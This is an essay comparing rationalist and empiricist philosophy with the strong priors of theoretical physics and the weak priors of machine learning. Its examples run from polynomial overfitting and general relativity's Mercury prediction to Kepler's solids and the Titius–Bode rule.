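# Strong priors in theoretical physics and weak priors in machine learning: rationalist and empiricist ways of modelling nature

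## What makes a scientific model rationalist or empiricist?

Rationalism and empiricism are rival accounts of where human knowledge comes from. Rationalists hold that reason, or the mind's own make-up, supplies some of what we know about the world, while empiricists hold that experience supplies all of it. Historians usually apply the labels to philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, calling Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz rationalists and Locke and Hume empiricists, though the debate goes back to Plato.

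The labels "rationalist" and "empiricist" have recently also been applied to ways of building scientific models. Theoretical physicists describe nature with a few laws that contain very few adjustable numbers, and they often argue for those laws from general principles before fitting them to data. In machine learning, programs improve by finding patterns in data. Its practitioners start with flexible functions that have up to billions of adjustable numbers, and use the data to set them. Mitra (2021), in *Fitting Elephants*, called the first approach rationalist and the second empiricist. Whether the names fit depends on what rationalist and empiricist philosophers disagreed about, and on how closely a modeller's starting assumptions resemble what those philosophers called a priori knowledge.

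### The dispute over a priori knowledge

We know something a priori if our justification for it does not appeal to experience, and a posteriori if it does. For example, we see by direct insight, which philosophers call intuition, that three is prime and greater than two, and we deduce that some prime number is greater than two. Rationalists extend this to the external world. Descartes thought that intuition and deduction could establish that God exists and that mind and body are distinct substances. Rationalists also hold that some of our knowledge, or some of our concepts, are innate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004) explains that experience may bring an innate idea to consciousness but does not provide the idea's content.

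Plato's *Phaedo* contains the classic example. Socrates observes that we can see two sticks as equal, although we have never seen two that were exactly equal. Yet we understand perfect equality well enough to notice that the sticks fall short of it. Socrates concludes that the idea cannot have come from the sticks, so we must have had it before birth. Philosophers now call this form of reasoning the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. It holds that the senses provide too little to account for what we know, so something in us must supply the rest. Noam Chomsky later used it to argue that children bring an innate grammatical endowment to learning their first language.

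The argument's steps are hard to state exactly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness*, and it relies on Plato's theory of Forms (the eternal originals, such as Equality itself, that sensible things imperfectly copy), whose content is itself unclear. An empiricist can also trace the idea of equality to experience, since we see pairs of sticks that differ a lot and pairs that differ a little, and can imagine the difference shrinking to nothing. Descartes answered a similar objection about the idea of infinity. He argued that we do not reach the infinite by negating the finite, because we recognise ourselves as limited only by comparison with something unlimited that we already have in mind.

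Locke attacked the doctrine of innate principles with a dilemma. If innate principles are ones that everybody consciously accepts, there are none, since small children do not assent even to "whatever is, is". If "innate" means only that we have the capacity to come to know something, then everything we learn is innate and the doctrine has no content. Leibniz answered that the mind resembles a block of marble whose veins already outline the figure of Hercules, which the sculptor then uncovers. He also argued that the senses give us only instances, and no number of instances can show that something must be true, yet in mathematics we do know that some things must be true.

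Hume's reply to such arguments matters most for physics. He divided everything we can know into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Euclid's theorems would stay true if nature contained no triangles, because they concern only relations between our ideas. Matters of fact, which on this division include the laws of nature, could always conceivably be otherwise, so we can learn them only from experience. Empiricists can therefore accept intuition and deduction while denying that we can learn anything about the external world from these alone.

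Few of the historical figures were wholly rationalist or wholly empiricist. Descartes gave sense experience a crucial role in natural philosophy, and Locke thought that reason could establish God's existence and the truths of morality. These positions are consistent because each thesis applies to one subject at a time, so a person can be a rationalist about mathematics and an empiricist about chemistry. Nativism, the view that the mind starts out with ideas or principles of its own, differs from rationalism, which concerns what we can know through reason. The same philosophers usually held both views, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on innateness describes Chomsky's present-day followers as nativists who are firmly anti-rationalist.

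Kant tried to find a position between rationalism and empiricism. He agreed with the empiricists that all our ideas originate with experience, but held that the mind structures experience by arranging whatever it receives in space and time and under categories such as cause and effect. On his view, this explains how we can know something substantive about experience in advance, much as we can know before a digital camera takes a picture that the picture will have a grid of pixels. Such knowledge covers only the world as it appears to us, not things as they are in themselves.

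### From sources of knowledge to assumptions before fitting

In modelling, the question of where knowledge comes from becomes a question of how much the modeller assumes before fitting the data. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two critics of neural networks, made a similar connection in a 1988 passage quoted in *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026). They described the empiricist view as holding that all learning is statistical inference carried out by adjusting parameters, and the rationalist view as holding that some learning consists of framing a theory and then testing it against evidence.

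A small example shows what is at stake. Bishop (2006), in *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, a widely used textbook, takes ten points from one full wave of a sine curve, adds a little random noise to each, and fits them with polynomials of the form

$$y(x) = w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + \dots + w_Mx^M .$$

The coefficients $w_0, \dots, w_M$ are the model's parameters, the numbers set by fitting. Bishop fits them by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the curve and the points. The modeller picks the order $M$ before fitting.

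With $M=1$ the curve is a straight line with two parameters, which cannot follow the wave and misses most of the points. With $M=9$ there are ten parameters, just enough for the curve to pass through all ten points, so the error on the training data, the data used for fitting, falls to zero. Passing exactly through every training point, noise included, is called interpolation. To do this, some of the coefficients have to reach about a million in size, with opposite signs, and the curve swings wildly between the points. When Bishop tests it on a hundred new points from the same source, the error is very large. Good prediction on data not used in the fitting is called generalisation, and the ninth-order polynomial does not generalise. The line also predicts poorly, because it has too few parameters to follow the wave. A cubic, with four parameters, comes close to the true wave.

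Deciding on a line before seeing the points is an example of a strong prior. A prior is whatever a modeller or a learning method assumes in advance of the data. In Bayesian statistics it has an exact form, a probability $P(h)$ attached to each hypothesis $h$, which the data $D$ then revise:

$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h).$$

A strong prior concentrates probability on a few hypotheses, while a weak prior spreads it over many. Physicists often use strong priors. Someone who hangs weights on a spring usually assumes Hooke's law (the force is proportional to the stretch) and uses the measurements only to find the stiffness, a single number. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) gives this example and contrasts it with the usual situation in machine learning, where nobody knows the form of the right equation.

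One might hope to do without priors and let the data speak. Raising the order of Bishop's polynomial by one more step shows why that fails. A tenth-order polynomial has eleven parameters for ten points, and a model with more parameters than data values is overparameterised. Let $p(x)$ be the ninth-order curve that passes through all ten points. Then

$$p(x) + c\,(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_{10})$$

also passes through all of them, whatever the value of $c$, because the added term is zero at every point. There are infinitely many perfect fits, they disagree everywhere else, and nothing in the data favours one over another. This is Hume's problem of induction in algebraic dress: what we have observed does not settle what we have not.

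Something other than the data must therefore determine the choice. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this "bias" in 1980. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) reports that he also proved that a learning algorithm without it can do no better than memorise its examples. It is now usually called inductive bias, the tendency of a method to choose some functions over others that fit the same data equally well. No learner is a blank-slate empiricist. An astronomer who fits a power law to scattered measurements has an inductive bias, and so does every neural network.

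Inductive biases differ in how much they forbid. Allowing only straight lines is a hard bias, since it rules every other curve out. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends soft biases, which disfavour some functions without excluding them, and illustrates the idea with a polynomial of very high order. Alongside the misfit to the data, the fitting procedure minimises a penalty

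$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

which makes large coefficients more expensive the higher the power of $x$ they multiply. In Bayesian terms this amounts to a bell-shaped prior on each coefficient, narrower for the higher powers. If the points happen to lie on a line, the procedure returns something close to a line, although the model could have produced countless other curves through the same points. If they lie on something more complicated, the higher powers come into play. In Wilson's experiments a fifteenth-order polynomial with a penalty of this sort predicted at least as well as both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-order polynomial, on simple and complicated curves and with small and large data sets. The number of parameters in a model is therefore a poor guide to how strong its prior is.

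How useful strong assumptions are also depends on how much data there is. The 2018 introduction for physicists describes a test in which the true curve was a tenth-order polynomial. With a hundred very noisy points, straight lines and cubics predicted new points better than tenth-order polynomials did, even though only the tenth-order family included the true curve, because the more flexible curves fitted the noise. With ten thousand points, the tenth-order fit was clearly better, but only within the range of the training data, from $x=0$ to $x=1$. Soon after $x=1.05$, the predictions went badly wrong. The hundredfold increase in data did little to improve extrapolation, which is prediction outside the range of the training data.

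### Mitra's scheme: physical law, brains and deep networks

Mitra places three ways of modelling the world on a line from rationalism to empiricism. Physical law is at the rationalist end, and Mitra puts its number of parameters at roughly zero. The conservation of mass-energy, for example, has no adjustable parameters. The paper's title comes from a joke by the mathematician John von Neumann that one can fit an elephant with four free parameters. The joke reflects physicists' suspicion of any theory that fits because it has enough adjustable parameters.

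Deep networks are at the empiricist end. They are functions built from many layers of simple units, and their parameters are the strengths of the connections between units. Mitra characterises them by a huge number of parameters, a comparably huge number of measurements, and weak priors that enter through the engineer's rather ad hoc choice of how to arrange the layers. Training often drives the error on the training data to nearly zero, so these networks interpolate, as Bishop's ninth-order polynomial did. Unlike the polynomial, they often still predict well, and mathematicians have proved that some simpler methods can also do so while interpolating noisy data.

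Mitra places the brains of complex animals between the two. A brain resembles a deep network in having an enormous number of potential connections between neurons, but it learns from far less data. People need many fewer games than a learning program does to reach a similar score at a video game, and some animal behaviour needs hardly any training. Mitra attributes the difference to innate structure, much of it in the wiring plan between groups of similar neurons. This plan is specific to each species and encoded in its genome, and experience then adjusts the individual connections within it.

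The number of parameters in a model and the strength of its priors are separate properties. The brain is the most instructive example because it has many parameters and strong priors. It therefore fits awkwardly on a single line running from physics, which has few parameters and strong priors, to deep networks, which have many parameters and weak priors. Wilson's penalised polynomial is a smaller example of the same combination as the brain. The comparison with the rationalist and empiricist philosophers depends on the strength of the prior, and the parameter count is at best a rough sign of it.

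### Where the analogy strains

A prior in statistics comes before a particular set of data, but unlike a priori knowledge in the philosophers' sense, it need not come before all experience. The student with the spring assumes Hooke's law before taking a reading, but physicists learned the law from springs. Similarly, if natural selection shaped the brain's innate wiring, that wiring comes before the individual animal's experience but reflects what happened to its ancestors. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, notes that one prominent group of cognitive scientists who build Bayesian models of the mind argues for a rich package of mental "startup software" but is officially agnostic on whether children are born with it or learn it very early. Kant's position allows for either. If damage to a camera blurs one corner of every later picture, the blur is acquired, yet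 it plays the same part in those pictures as the original grid of pixels.

Innate principles and statistical priors also differ in the justification they need. Rationalists claimed to *know* their innate principles, and their critics asked what entitled them to that claim. Kant objected that even if a truthful God had planted certain principles in us, that would not help, because we could not reliably tell which ones they were. A statistician can use a prior without claiming to know that it is true. It may be a guess, a convenience or a deliberate simplification, and it is justified if the predictions turn out well. Bishop's straight line, for example, was a strong prior even though it was false.

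The fit is also loose at the empiricist end, for a different reason. Locke and Hume denied that the mind starts with ideas, but they accepted that it has inborn faculties such as memory and imagination. Buckner argues on these grounds that both radical positions are false, and that the remaining dispute is about how much of the innate equipment is specialised for particular subjects, such as number or other people's minds, and how much is general-purpose. By this standard, a deep network with a built-in architecture but no built-in facts counts as empiricist. Rothschild points out that the success of such networks gives empiricism only limited direct support, because a single learning mechanism that works for vision, language and games is compatible with a good deal of specialised innate structure in people. Their success does, however, undermine an old argument for rationalism, made from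 Plato's *Meno* to Fodor, that knowledge must be innate because nobody can give a workable account of how it might be learned.

Physical law is an imperfect example of rationalism too. Mitra describes physicists as adopting theories a priori and revising them when the evidence contradicts them. But a proposition that an experiment can overturn looks like one of Hume's matters of fact, although some philosophers reply that a principle can be both a priori and revisable. Physicists have also drawn directly on empiricist philosophy. Kant's followers could assume in advance that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein, who had read Hume's *Treatise* in about 1902, treated simultaneity as a concept learned from experience, which might therefore break down at speeds close to that of light. He later said that reading Hume and Ernst Mach had helped him decisively on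 this point, the central one in special relativity.

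## What do strong priors let physics do with little data?

Freeman Dyson told a story that shows why physicists take von Neumann's joke about the elephant seriously. In 1953 Dyson was a young professor at Cornell, working with a group of students on the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. They were calculating how mesons, short-lived particles that interact through this force, scatter off protons. Their curves agreed pretty well with the first accurate measurements of this scattering, which Enrico Fermi had made in Chicago, so Dyson took a bus there to show him the results.

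*A meeting with Enrico Fermi* (Dyson, 2004) describes what followed. Fermi hardly glanced at the graphs. He said that a calculation should have either a clear physical picture behind it or a precise, self-consistent formalism, and that this one had neither. To get finite answers, Dyson's group had cut off parts of the calculation by hand, using numbers they were free to choose. When Dyson pointed to the agreement with experiment, Fermi asked how many such numbers there were, and Dyson counted four. Fermi then quoted his friend von Neumann: "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", and with a fifth he could make it wiggle its trunk. In a Web of Stories interview, Dyson remembered Fermi adding that he therefore did not find the agreement very impressive.

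Fermi was right about the theory. Mesons and protons consist of quarks, which nobody had yet proposed, and Dyson later concluded that no theory of the strong force could have been adequate without them. The data had not shown this.

A theory with four adjustable numbers can usually match four measurements, just as Bishop's ten-parameter polynomial matches its ten points, so only its success with further measurements counts in its favour. Even a graph with dozens of points may provide few further tests if the points lie on a smooth curve, because a few numbers can describe many smooth curves.

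### Where the priors come from

A theorist who wants few free parameters has to rule out most conceivable theories before looking at the data. Physicists do this mainly with symmetries, conservation laws, locality and the requirement that a new theory agree with established ones.

A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws the same. Suppose the interaction energy of two particles depends in an unknown way on their positions and the time, which makes it a function of seven variables, three coordinates for each particle and one for the time. If the laws are the same everywhere, only the particles' relative position can matter, which leaves three coordinates and the time. If the laws do not change over time, the time drops out. If no direction in space is special, only the distance between the particles remains. These three symmetries reduce the number of measurements needed to tabulate the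 function at ten values of each variable from ten million to ten.

Symmetries also imply conservation laws. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that, in theories of the standard mathematical form, every continuous symmetry has a corresponding quantity that never changes. Momentum is conserved because the laws are the same everywhere, energy because they are the same at all times, and angular momentum because they are the same in all directions. Physicists trust these conservation laws even when measurements seem to violate them. In one kind of radioactivity, beta decay, the electron that comes out usually has less energy than the nucleus lost. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle carries off the rest. Quevedo and Schachner (2024) call this a bold proposal in *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model*. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected the particle, now known as the neutrino,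 only in 1956.

Locality means that what happens at a point depends only on conditions right around it. In his 1996 talk *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, Weinberg used a related principle, that experiments far apart give uncorrelated results. He argued that any theory combining this principle with special relativity and quantum mechanics will very probably look like a quantum field theory at low enough energies, with particles as bundles of energy in fields that fill space. He said he could not state this claim precisely enough to prove it, and called it a folk theorem.

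Finally, a new theory must reproduce the old one's predictions wherever experiments have confirmed them. For example, any theory of gravity has to give Newton's law for slow bodies in weak fields. A theory that does so matches centuries of astronomical observations without having to be fitted to them.

### From a massless particle to Einstein's equations

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, shows how much such constraints can determine. Einstein derived it in 1915 by treating gravity as the curvature of space and time. Particle physicists later found a different derivation, which starts with special relativity in flat space and reaches curvature only at the end.

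In quantum theory, forces come from the exchange of particles, and the mass and spin of the exchanged particle largely determine what the force is like. Spin is a particle's built-in angular momentum, and it comes in multiples of one half. Since gravity has an unlimited range, its carrier should have no mass. The carrier's spin can be found by elimination. *Lectures on gravitation* (2017) rules out half-integer spins because their fields have no classical limit, so they cannot add up to an everyday force. It rules out spin 1 because masses would then repel each other, as like charges do in electricity. A spin-0 carrier would make masses attract, but it would not bend light, and astronomers have seen the sun bend starlight, so the next candidate is spin 2.

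Weinberg found that relativity then severely restricts how such a particle, the graviton, can interact. Consider a collision in which a graviton of very low energy also escapes. Let $p_i$ be the energy and momentum of particle $i$, and $\kappa_i$ the strength with which gravity acts on it. Observers who move relative to one another will agree on the probability of this event only if

$$\sum_{\text{in}} \kappa_i\, p_i = \sum_{\text{out}} \kappa_i\, p_i .$$

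Conservation of energy and momentum requires the same equation without the $\kappa_i$. Ordinary collisions can satisfy both equations only if every $\kappa_i$ has the same value. Gravity must therefore act on everything in the same proportion to its energy and momentum, which is why different materials fall at the same rate. Physicists call this the equivalence principle. For a massless carrier with spin above 2, ordinary collisions can satisfy the corresponding condition only if the strengths are all zero, so such a particle cannot carry a long-range force.

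The remaining step is from the equivalence principle to the full equations. Deser (1970), in *Self-Interaction and Gauge Invariance*, began with the simplest equation for a massless spin-2 field $\phi$, whose source is the energy and momentum $T$ of matter. This equation is consistent only if matter conserves its energy and momentum by itself. But matter that feels gravity exchanges energy with the gravitational field, so it does not. The remedy is to include the field's own energy and momentum in the source. This changes the equation, and the new term brings energy and momentum of its own, which must be added too, and so on:

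$$G^{L}(\phi) \propto T + t_2(\phi) + t_3(\phi) + \dots$$

Here $G^L$ is the original linear expression in the field, and each $t_n$ is the correction required by the previous step. Deser found variables for which the process ends after a single step, and the result is Einstein's equations. All matter then moves as if space and time were curved, and the original flat background is no longer observable.

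Physicists still use the argument, for instance in *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026), but they disagree about how much it proves. In *From Gravitons to Gravity*, Padmanabhan objected that infinitely many expressions could serve as the field's energy and momentum, and that the standard choice does not lead to Einstein's theory. He also thought some derivations contain steps nobody would have guessed without knowing the answer. In *GR as a classical spin-2 theory?* (2024), Linnemann, Smeenk and Baker accept that the argument is useful for finding theories but deny that general relativity is just a theory of a field in flat space.

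These objections weaken the claim that someone who had never heard of general relativity could have reached it by pure reasoning. They do less to weaken the claim that gravity could hardly have been otherwise, which has independent support. *General Relativity from Causality* (2017) found that, at leading order, every way of coupling a spin-2 particle to matter violates causality except general relativity's. The argument for general relativity still relies on observation. Philosophers call it an eliminative induction, according to *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics* (2019), and one of its premises is that gravity bends light, which is an empirical fact. The argument leaves the theory of gravity with only one number that matters in the solar system, Newton's constant $G$, which physicists had already measured.

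### Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds

General relativity had no number left to adjust, so if its prediction for Mercury's orbit had been wrong, it could not have been tuned to fit. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point nearest the sun, moves forward. Seen from the earth, it advances by 5,599 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) attributes about 5,025 of these to the slow wobble of the earth's axis and 531 to the pull of the other planets. Newton's theory leaves the remaining 43 unexplained.

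In general relativity, an orbit around the sun turns by an extra angle on each circuit:

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{a(1-e^2)c^2}.$$

Here $M$ is the sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the length of the ellipse and $e$ its eccentricity, a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury, $GM = 1.327\times10^{20}\ \text{m}^3/\text{s}^2$, $a = 5.79\times10^{10}$ m and $e = 0.2056$. The formula gives $5.02\times10^{-7}$ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43.0 arcseconds. Every number in the calculation comes from other measurements.

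Each rival explanation had at least one adjustable quantity. Astronomers proposed an unseen planet of unknown mass, rings of matter around the sun, and a slightly flattened sun. Simon Newcomb suggested in 1895 that gravity might fall off with a power of distance slightly different from 2. A power of about 2.00000016 produces the missing 43 arcseconds, but slightly different powers would have produced 20 or 90.

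Einstein had known of the discrepancy for years, and an earlier version of his theory gave only 18 arcseconds, so the figure of 43 was not a prediction of something unknown. Still, the final equations left him no way to tune the result.

### The cost of a free parameter

Bayes's rule quantifies how much a correct prediction supports a theory that allows few outcomes. Jefferys and Berger give the example of a friend, known for practical jokes, who tosses a coin that keeps landing heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads, while a fair coin lands heads five times in a row with probability 1/32. Five heads therefore multiply the odds in favour of the two-headed coin by 32, although a fair coin could also produce them. Neither hypothesis has an adjustable parameter, and the odds shift because the two-headed coin allows only one outcome.

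The same reasoning applies to theories with parameters. If a model $M$ has one parameter $\lambda$, the probability that it gives to the data $D$ is an average over all the values that $\lambda$ might have:

$$P(D\mid M)=\int P(D\mid \lambda,M)\,P(\lambda\mid M)\,d\lambda .$$

Suppose that the prior is flat over a range $\Delta\lambda$, and that the data pick out a best value $\hat\lambda$ with standard deviation $\delta\lambda$, much smaller than the range. The integral is then approximately

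$$P(D\mid M)\approx P(D\mid\hat\lambda,M)\times\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\delta\lambda}{\Delta\lambda}.$$

The first factor measures how well the model fits at its best. The second is the Occam factor, named after William of Ockham's maxim that explanations should be no more complicated than necessary. *Bayesian model selection* explains that this factor penalises the model because the range of parameter values allowed beforehand is generally much wider than the range the data permit. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, notes that people often defend the maxim on grounds of beauty, but in this derivation it follows from the rules of probability.

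For Mercury, Jefferys and Berger used a measurement that the astronomer Charles Lane Poor, an opponent of relativity, published in 1921. It gave an unexplained advance of 41.6 arcseconds a century, with a standard deviation of about 2. A theory that predicts exactly 43 gives this measurement a probability density of

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{41.6-43}{2}\right)^2\right]\approx 0.16 \text{ per arcsecond}.$$

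A theory that allows any value across a range of 100 arcseconds can match 41.6 exactly, so the probability density at its best fit is higher, at 0.20. Multiplying by its Occam factor of $\sqrt{2\pi}\times 2/100$, or about 0.05, reduces the density to 0.01. The measurement therefore favours the rigid theory by about 16 to 1.

Jefferys and Berger instead give the flexible theory a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 50 arcseconds, and get a ratio of 28.6 to 1. They also show that the ratio is at least 15 to 1 for any prior that is symmetric about zero and decreases on either side. But some assumption about the range is unavoidable. If astronomers had had independent reasons to expect a value between 40 and 46 arcseconds, the flexible theory would have done almost as well as Einstein's.

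Odds of 16 to 1 are also modest, since they amount to four doublings, or four bits of evidence. *Einstein's Arrogance* notes that selecting one hypothesis from a hundred million takes about 27 bits, even if the person doing it calls it a hunch. Most of the evidence for general relativity in 1921 must therefore have come from what led Einstein to it, such as the experiments behind special relativity and the observation that all bodies fall alike. A few new measurements were enough because the prior already rested on many earlier ones.

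### How many numbers physics needs

The Standard Model, which covers all known particles and every force except gravity, has 19 parameters by the usual count. *Multi-Hadron Scattering from Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics* (2026) lists them as three force strengths, nine masses of quarks and charged leptons (the electron and its two heavier relatives), four numbers for quark mixing, two for the Higgs field, and one angle for the strong force. A finite set of experiments fixes all 19, and the theory then has definite consequences for infinitely many other experiments.

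Other counts differ slightly. *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026) gives at least 18, leaving out the angle. The original model treats neutrinos as massless. Giving them masses raises the total to 26, or to 28 if neutrinos are their own antiparticles, according to *Fundamental or Composite?* (2026). Even that list is incomplete. *Fundamental Physics in 2025* (2025) lists dark matter and the surplus of matter over antimatter among the facts that require something beyond the model.

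Symmetry does not determine most of these numbers. *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025) notes that the symmetries behind the forces require only three of them, the strengths of the forces, and that the rest are introduced with the Higgs field, which gives the particles their masses. Physicists can explain why certain forces act on the electron, but not why it has its particular mass. Many consider the number of parameters a defect of the model.

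The most precise test of the theory concerns the electron's magnetism. Paul Dirac's equation of 1928 sets its strength at exactly 1 in suitable units. Weinberg points out that Dirac could have added a term allowing any strength. Physicists later had a reason to leave it out, because they required theories to be renormalisable, meaning that a finite number of measured constants can absorb all the infinities in the calculations. Without that term, physicists can calculate how far the electron's interaction with the fields around it raises the magnetism's strength above 1. The largest contribution, which Julian Schwinger worked out in 1948, is $\alpha/2\pi \approx 0.00116$, where $\alpha$ measures the strength of electromagnetism.

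In 2023 physicists at Northwestern University measured the strength as 1.00115965218059, with an uncertainty in the last two digits. The calculated value, which includes thousands of smaller contributions, agrees to about one part in a trillion. The calculation takes $\alpha$ from separate experiments on recoiling atoms. The two best of these disagree slightly, which now limits how precisely the theory can be tested.

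Standard cosmology needs only six fitted numbers: the densities of ordinary and dark matter, the apparent size of sound waves in the early universe, the strength of the first ripples in density, how that strength varies with scale, and the share of ancient light that later gas scattered. With these six, cosmologists reproduce the pattern of faint temperature differences that the Planck satellite measured across the sky on some 2,500 angular scales. They also assume beforehand, for example, that space is flat and that the density of dark energy never changes. Galaxy surveys since 2024 have hinted that this density may change, and describing that would take more parameters.

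### Why so few numbers suffice

In his 1960 essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, Eugene Wigner pointed out that Newton could check the law of gravitation only to about 4 per cent, yet it proved accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. Wigner thought nobody had a rational explanation for this kind of success.

Part of the answer may be that small-scale detail has little effect on what happens at larger scales. Physicists express this with effective field theories, which are meant to hold only up to a certain energy. Weinberg argued that such a theory should include every term that its symmetries allow, however complicated. There are infinitely many of these, each with its own coefficient $c_n$, but at energy $E$ the more complicated ones contribute roughly

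$$c_n\left(\frac{E}{M}\right)^n,$$

where $M$ is a much higher energy at which new physics appears. At low energies only the first few terms are large enough to measure. In *On the Development of Effective Field Theory* (2021), Weinberg says that a theory of this kind cannot be wrong as long as its principles hold, because it assumes nothing else.

On this view general relativity is only the leading part of a longer theory. For Mercury, the quantum corrections are smaller than Newton's force by a factor of roughly $10^{91}$, so they can safely be left out. The electron's extra magnetic term is likewise allowed, but too small to notice. An effective theory resembles Wilson's penalised polynomial, which has many coefficients but limits the higher powers. Wilson's penalty favours small coefficients from the start, whereas the higher terms in an effective theory are small because the energy is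 low, and they grow as it rises. *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) describes the possibility that physics is a tower of such theories, each accurate in its own range of energies, with no final theory at the top.

A more sceptical reply to Wigner is that physicists choose phenomena that have simple laws. Mitra argues that physics advanced by ignoring most of what people observe. Its founders studied the orbits of planets rather than the wind, leaves and passers-by outside their windows, which no short equation describes. Planets are simple to model because they move through nearly empty space and the sun's pull on them is far stronger than any other force. Many other systems obey the same fundamental laws, but a short calculation can't predict their behaviour.

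In the 2025 talk *Relativity wasn't in the training set*, Cranmer questions whether the laws of physics are simple at all. In Cranmer's view, addition seems simple only because it has been useful so often that we are used to it, and physicists build new theories from tools that have already worked elsewhere. Cranmer offers some evidence from symbolic regression, an automated search for short formulas that fit data. The formulas predict new cases best when the search uses operations common in the field, even ones as obscure as the dilogarithm in particle physics. But shorter formulas also predict better than longer ones, so simplicity cannot be only familiarity. Cranmer also finds it strange that tools from one field work in another, and suggests that they do because all problems arise in the same universe with the same physics.

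Physicists' choice of convenient phenomena can explain why Newton's law fitted the moon and planets to within 4 per cent, but not why it later proved much more accurate. Effective theories explain that better, because they imply that the corrections to the leading term are tiny. But they assume relativity, quantum mechanics and locality, and nobody has explained why those principles hold so widely.

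## When have strong priors misled physicists, and what corrected them?

Physicists and astronomers once held some principles as firmly as they now hold relativity and locality, and for reasons that seemed good at the time, but later had to give them up. Johannes Kepler held two of these principles, and observations of Mars overturned only one of them.

### Kepler's solids and Kepler's circles

In 1595 Kepler was a young mathematics teacher in Graz and an early convert to Copernicus's sun-centred system. He wanted to know why there were six planets and what set their distances from the sun. Euclid had proved that there are exactly five regular solids, which, like the cube, have identical regular polygons as faces. Kepler proposed that God had spaced the spheres of the six planets so that one solid fitted into each of the five gaps. Geometry then fixes the relative distances. For instance,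 the radius of the sphere inside a cube is $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.577, times that of the sphere around it.

Kepler was after what he called an "a priori" foundation for Copernicus's system. He thought that Copernicus's own way of arguing, from observations, could make the system only probable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler*. The idea was reasonable for someone who believed that God had made the world and the human mind on the same mathematical plan, as a podcast episode, Opinionated History of Mathematics' *Rationalism versus empiricism*, points out. It also fitted quite well. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) gives Kepler's figures for the size of each inner orbit relative to the next one out, with allowance for the orbits being off-centre:

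| Planets | Solid between them | Ratio from the solid | Ratio from Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn and Jupiter | Cube | 0.577 | 0.635 |
| Jupiter and Mars | Tetrahedron | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Mars and Earth | Dodecahedron | 0.795 | 0.757 |
| Earth and Venus | Icosahedron | 0.795 | 0.794 |
| Venus and Mercury | Octahedron | 0.577 or 0.707 | 0.723 |

The second figure for Mercury reflects a concession by Kepler, who replaced the sphere inside the octahedron with a larger one that fits the square formed by four of its edges. He could also choose the order of the solids. The solids in each of two pairs have the same ratio, so the possible orders gave 30 different sequences of ratios. These choices gave the theory more freedom than its geometry suggests.

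His second prior, that planetary orbits are built out of circles, went back to antiquity. Kepler still held it when he began working on Mars in 1600 with the observations of Tycho Brahe, the most accurate of the time. After at least seventy trials he had a circular orbit that gave the planet's direction from the sun to within 2 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) but gave the wrong distances. When he moved the circle's centre to correct them, the error in direction grew to 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the moon's apparent width. Earlier systems had typically erred by several degrees, so nobody using them would have noticed so small an error. Kepler trusted Tycho's measurements, gave up the circle, and wrote that these 8 arcminutes alone had led to a complete reform of astronomy.

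Kepler's physical assumptions also contributed to this correction. He already had a model that fitted the directions to 2 arcminutes, but he rejected it because he thought a single physical cause must account for both directions and distances. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography notes that a slightly different "puffy-cheeked" curve fitted Tycho's observations as well as the ellipse did, and that Kepler dismissed it because of a mistake in his calculation. He settled on the ellipse once he could derive it from a magnetic force that he imagined coming from the sun. No such force drives the planets, so a false prior about physics helped him to replace the earlier false one.

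Kepler kept the solids despite all this. He used them again in 1619, and in a note of 1621 he conceded only that they could not explain how far each orbit departs from a circle centred on the sun. In 1781 William Herschel discovered a seventh planet, Uranus, which would have needed a sixth solid, but there are only five. Astronomers now attribute the spacing of the planets to accidents of the solar system's formation, so it has no geometric explanation of the kind Kepler wanted.

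### Two patterns in numbers

Another rule about planetary distances had more success before it failed. Johann Titius published it in 1766 and Johann Bode made it famous from 1772. In units of the earth's distance from the sun, it says

$$a = 0.4 + 0.3\times 2^{n},$$

with $n=0$ for Venus, 1 for the earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. Mercury gets 0.4 alone. Titius did not believe that the Creator would have left the place at $n=3$ empty. Uranus turned up at 19.2, where the rule gives 19.6 for $n=6$, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, the largest asteroid, at 2.77, where the rule gives 2.8 for the gap. These were predictions of things nobody had seen, which is more than Einstein could say of Mercury's 43 arcseconds.

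Neptune, discovered in 1846, is 30.1 astronomical units from the Sun, not 38.8 as the Titius–Bode rule predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams had used the rule as a starting point when they calculated the unseen planet's position from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. Newton's law still led observers to within a degree of Neptune, because over the few decades that mattered, errors in the calculated mass and orbital shape offset the error in distance.

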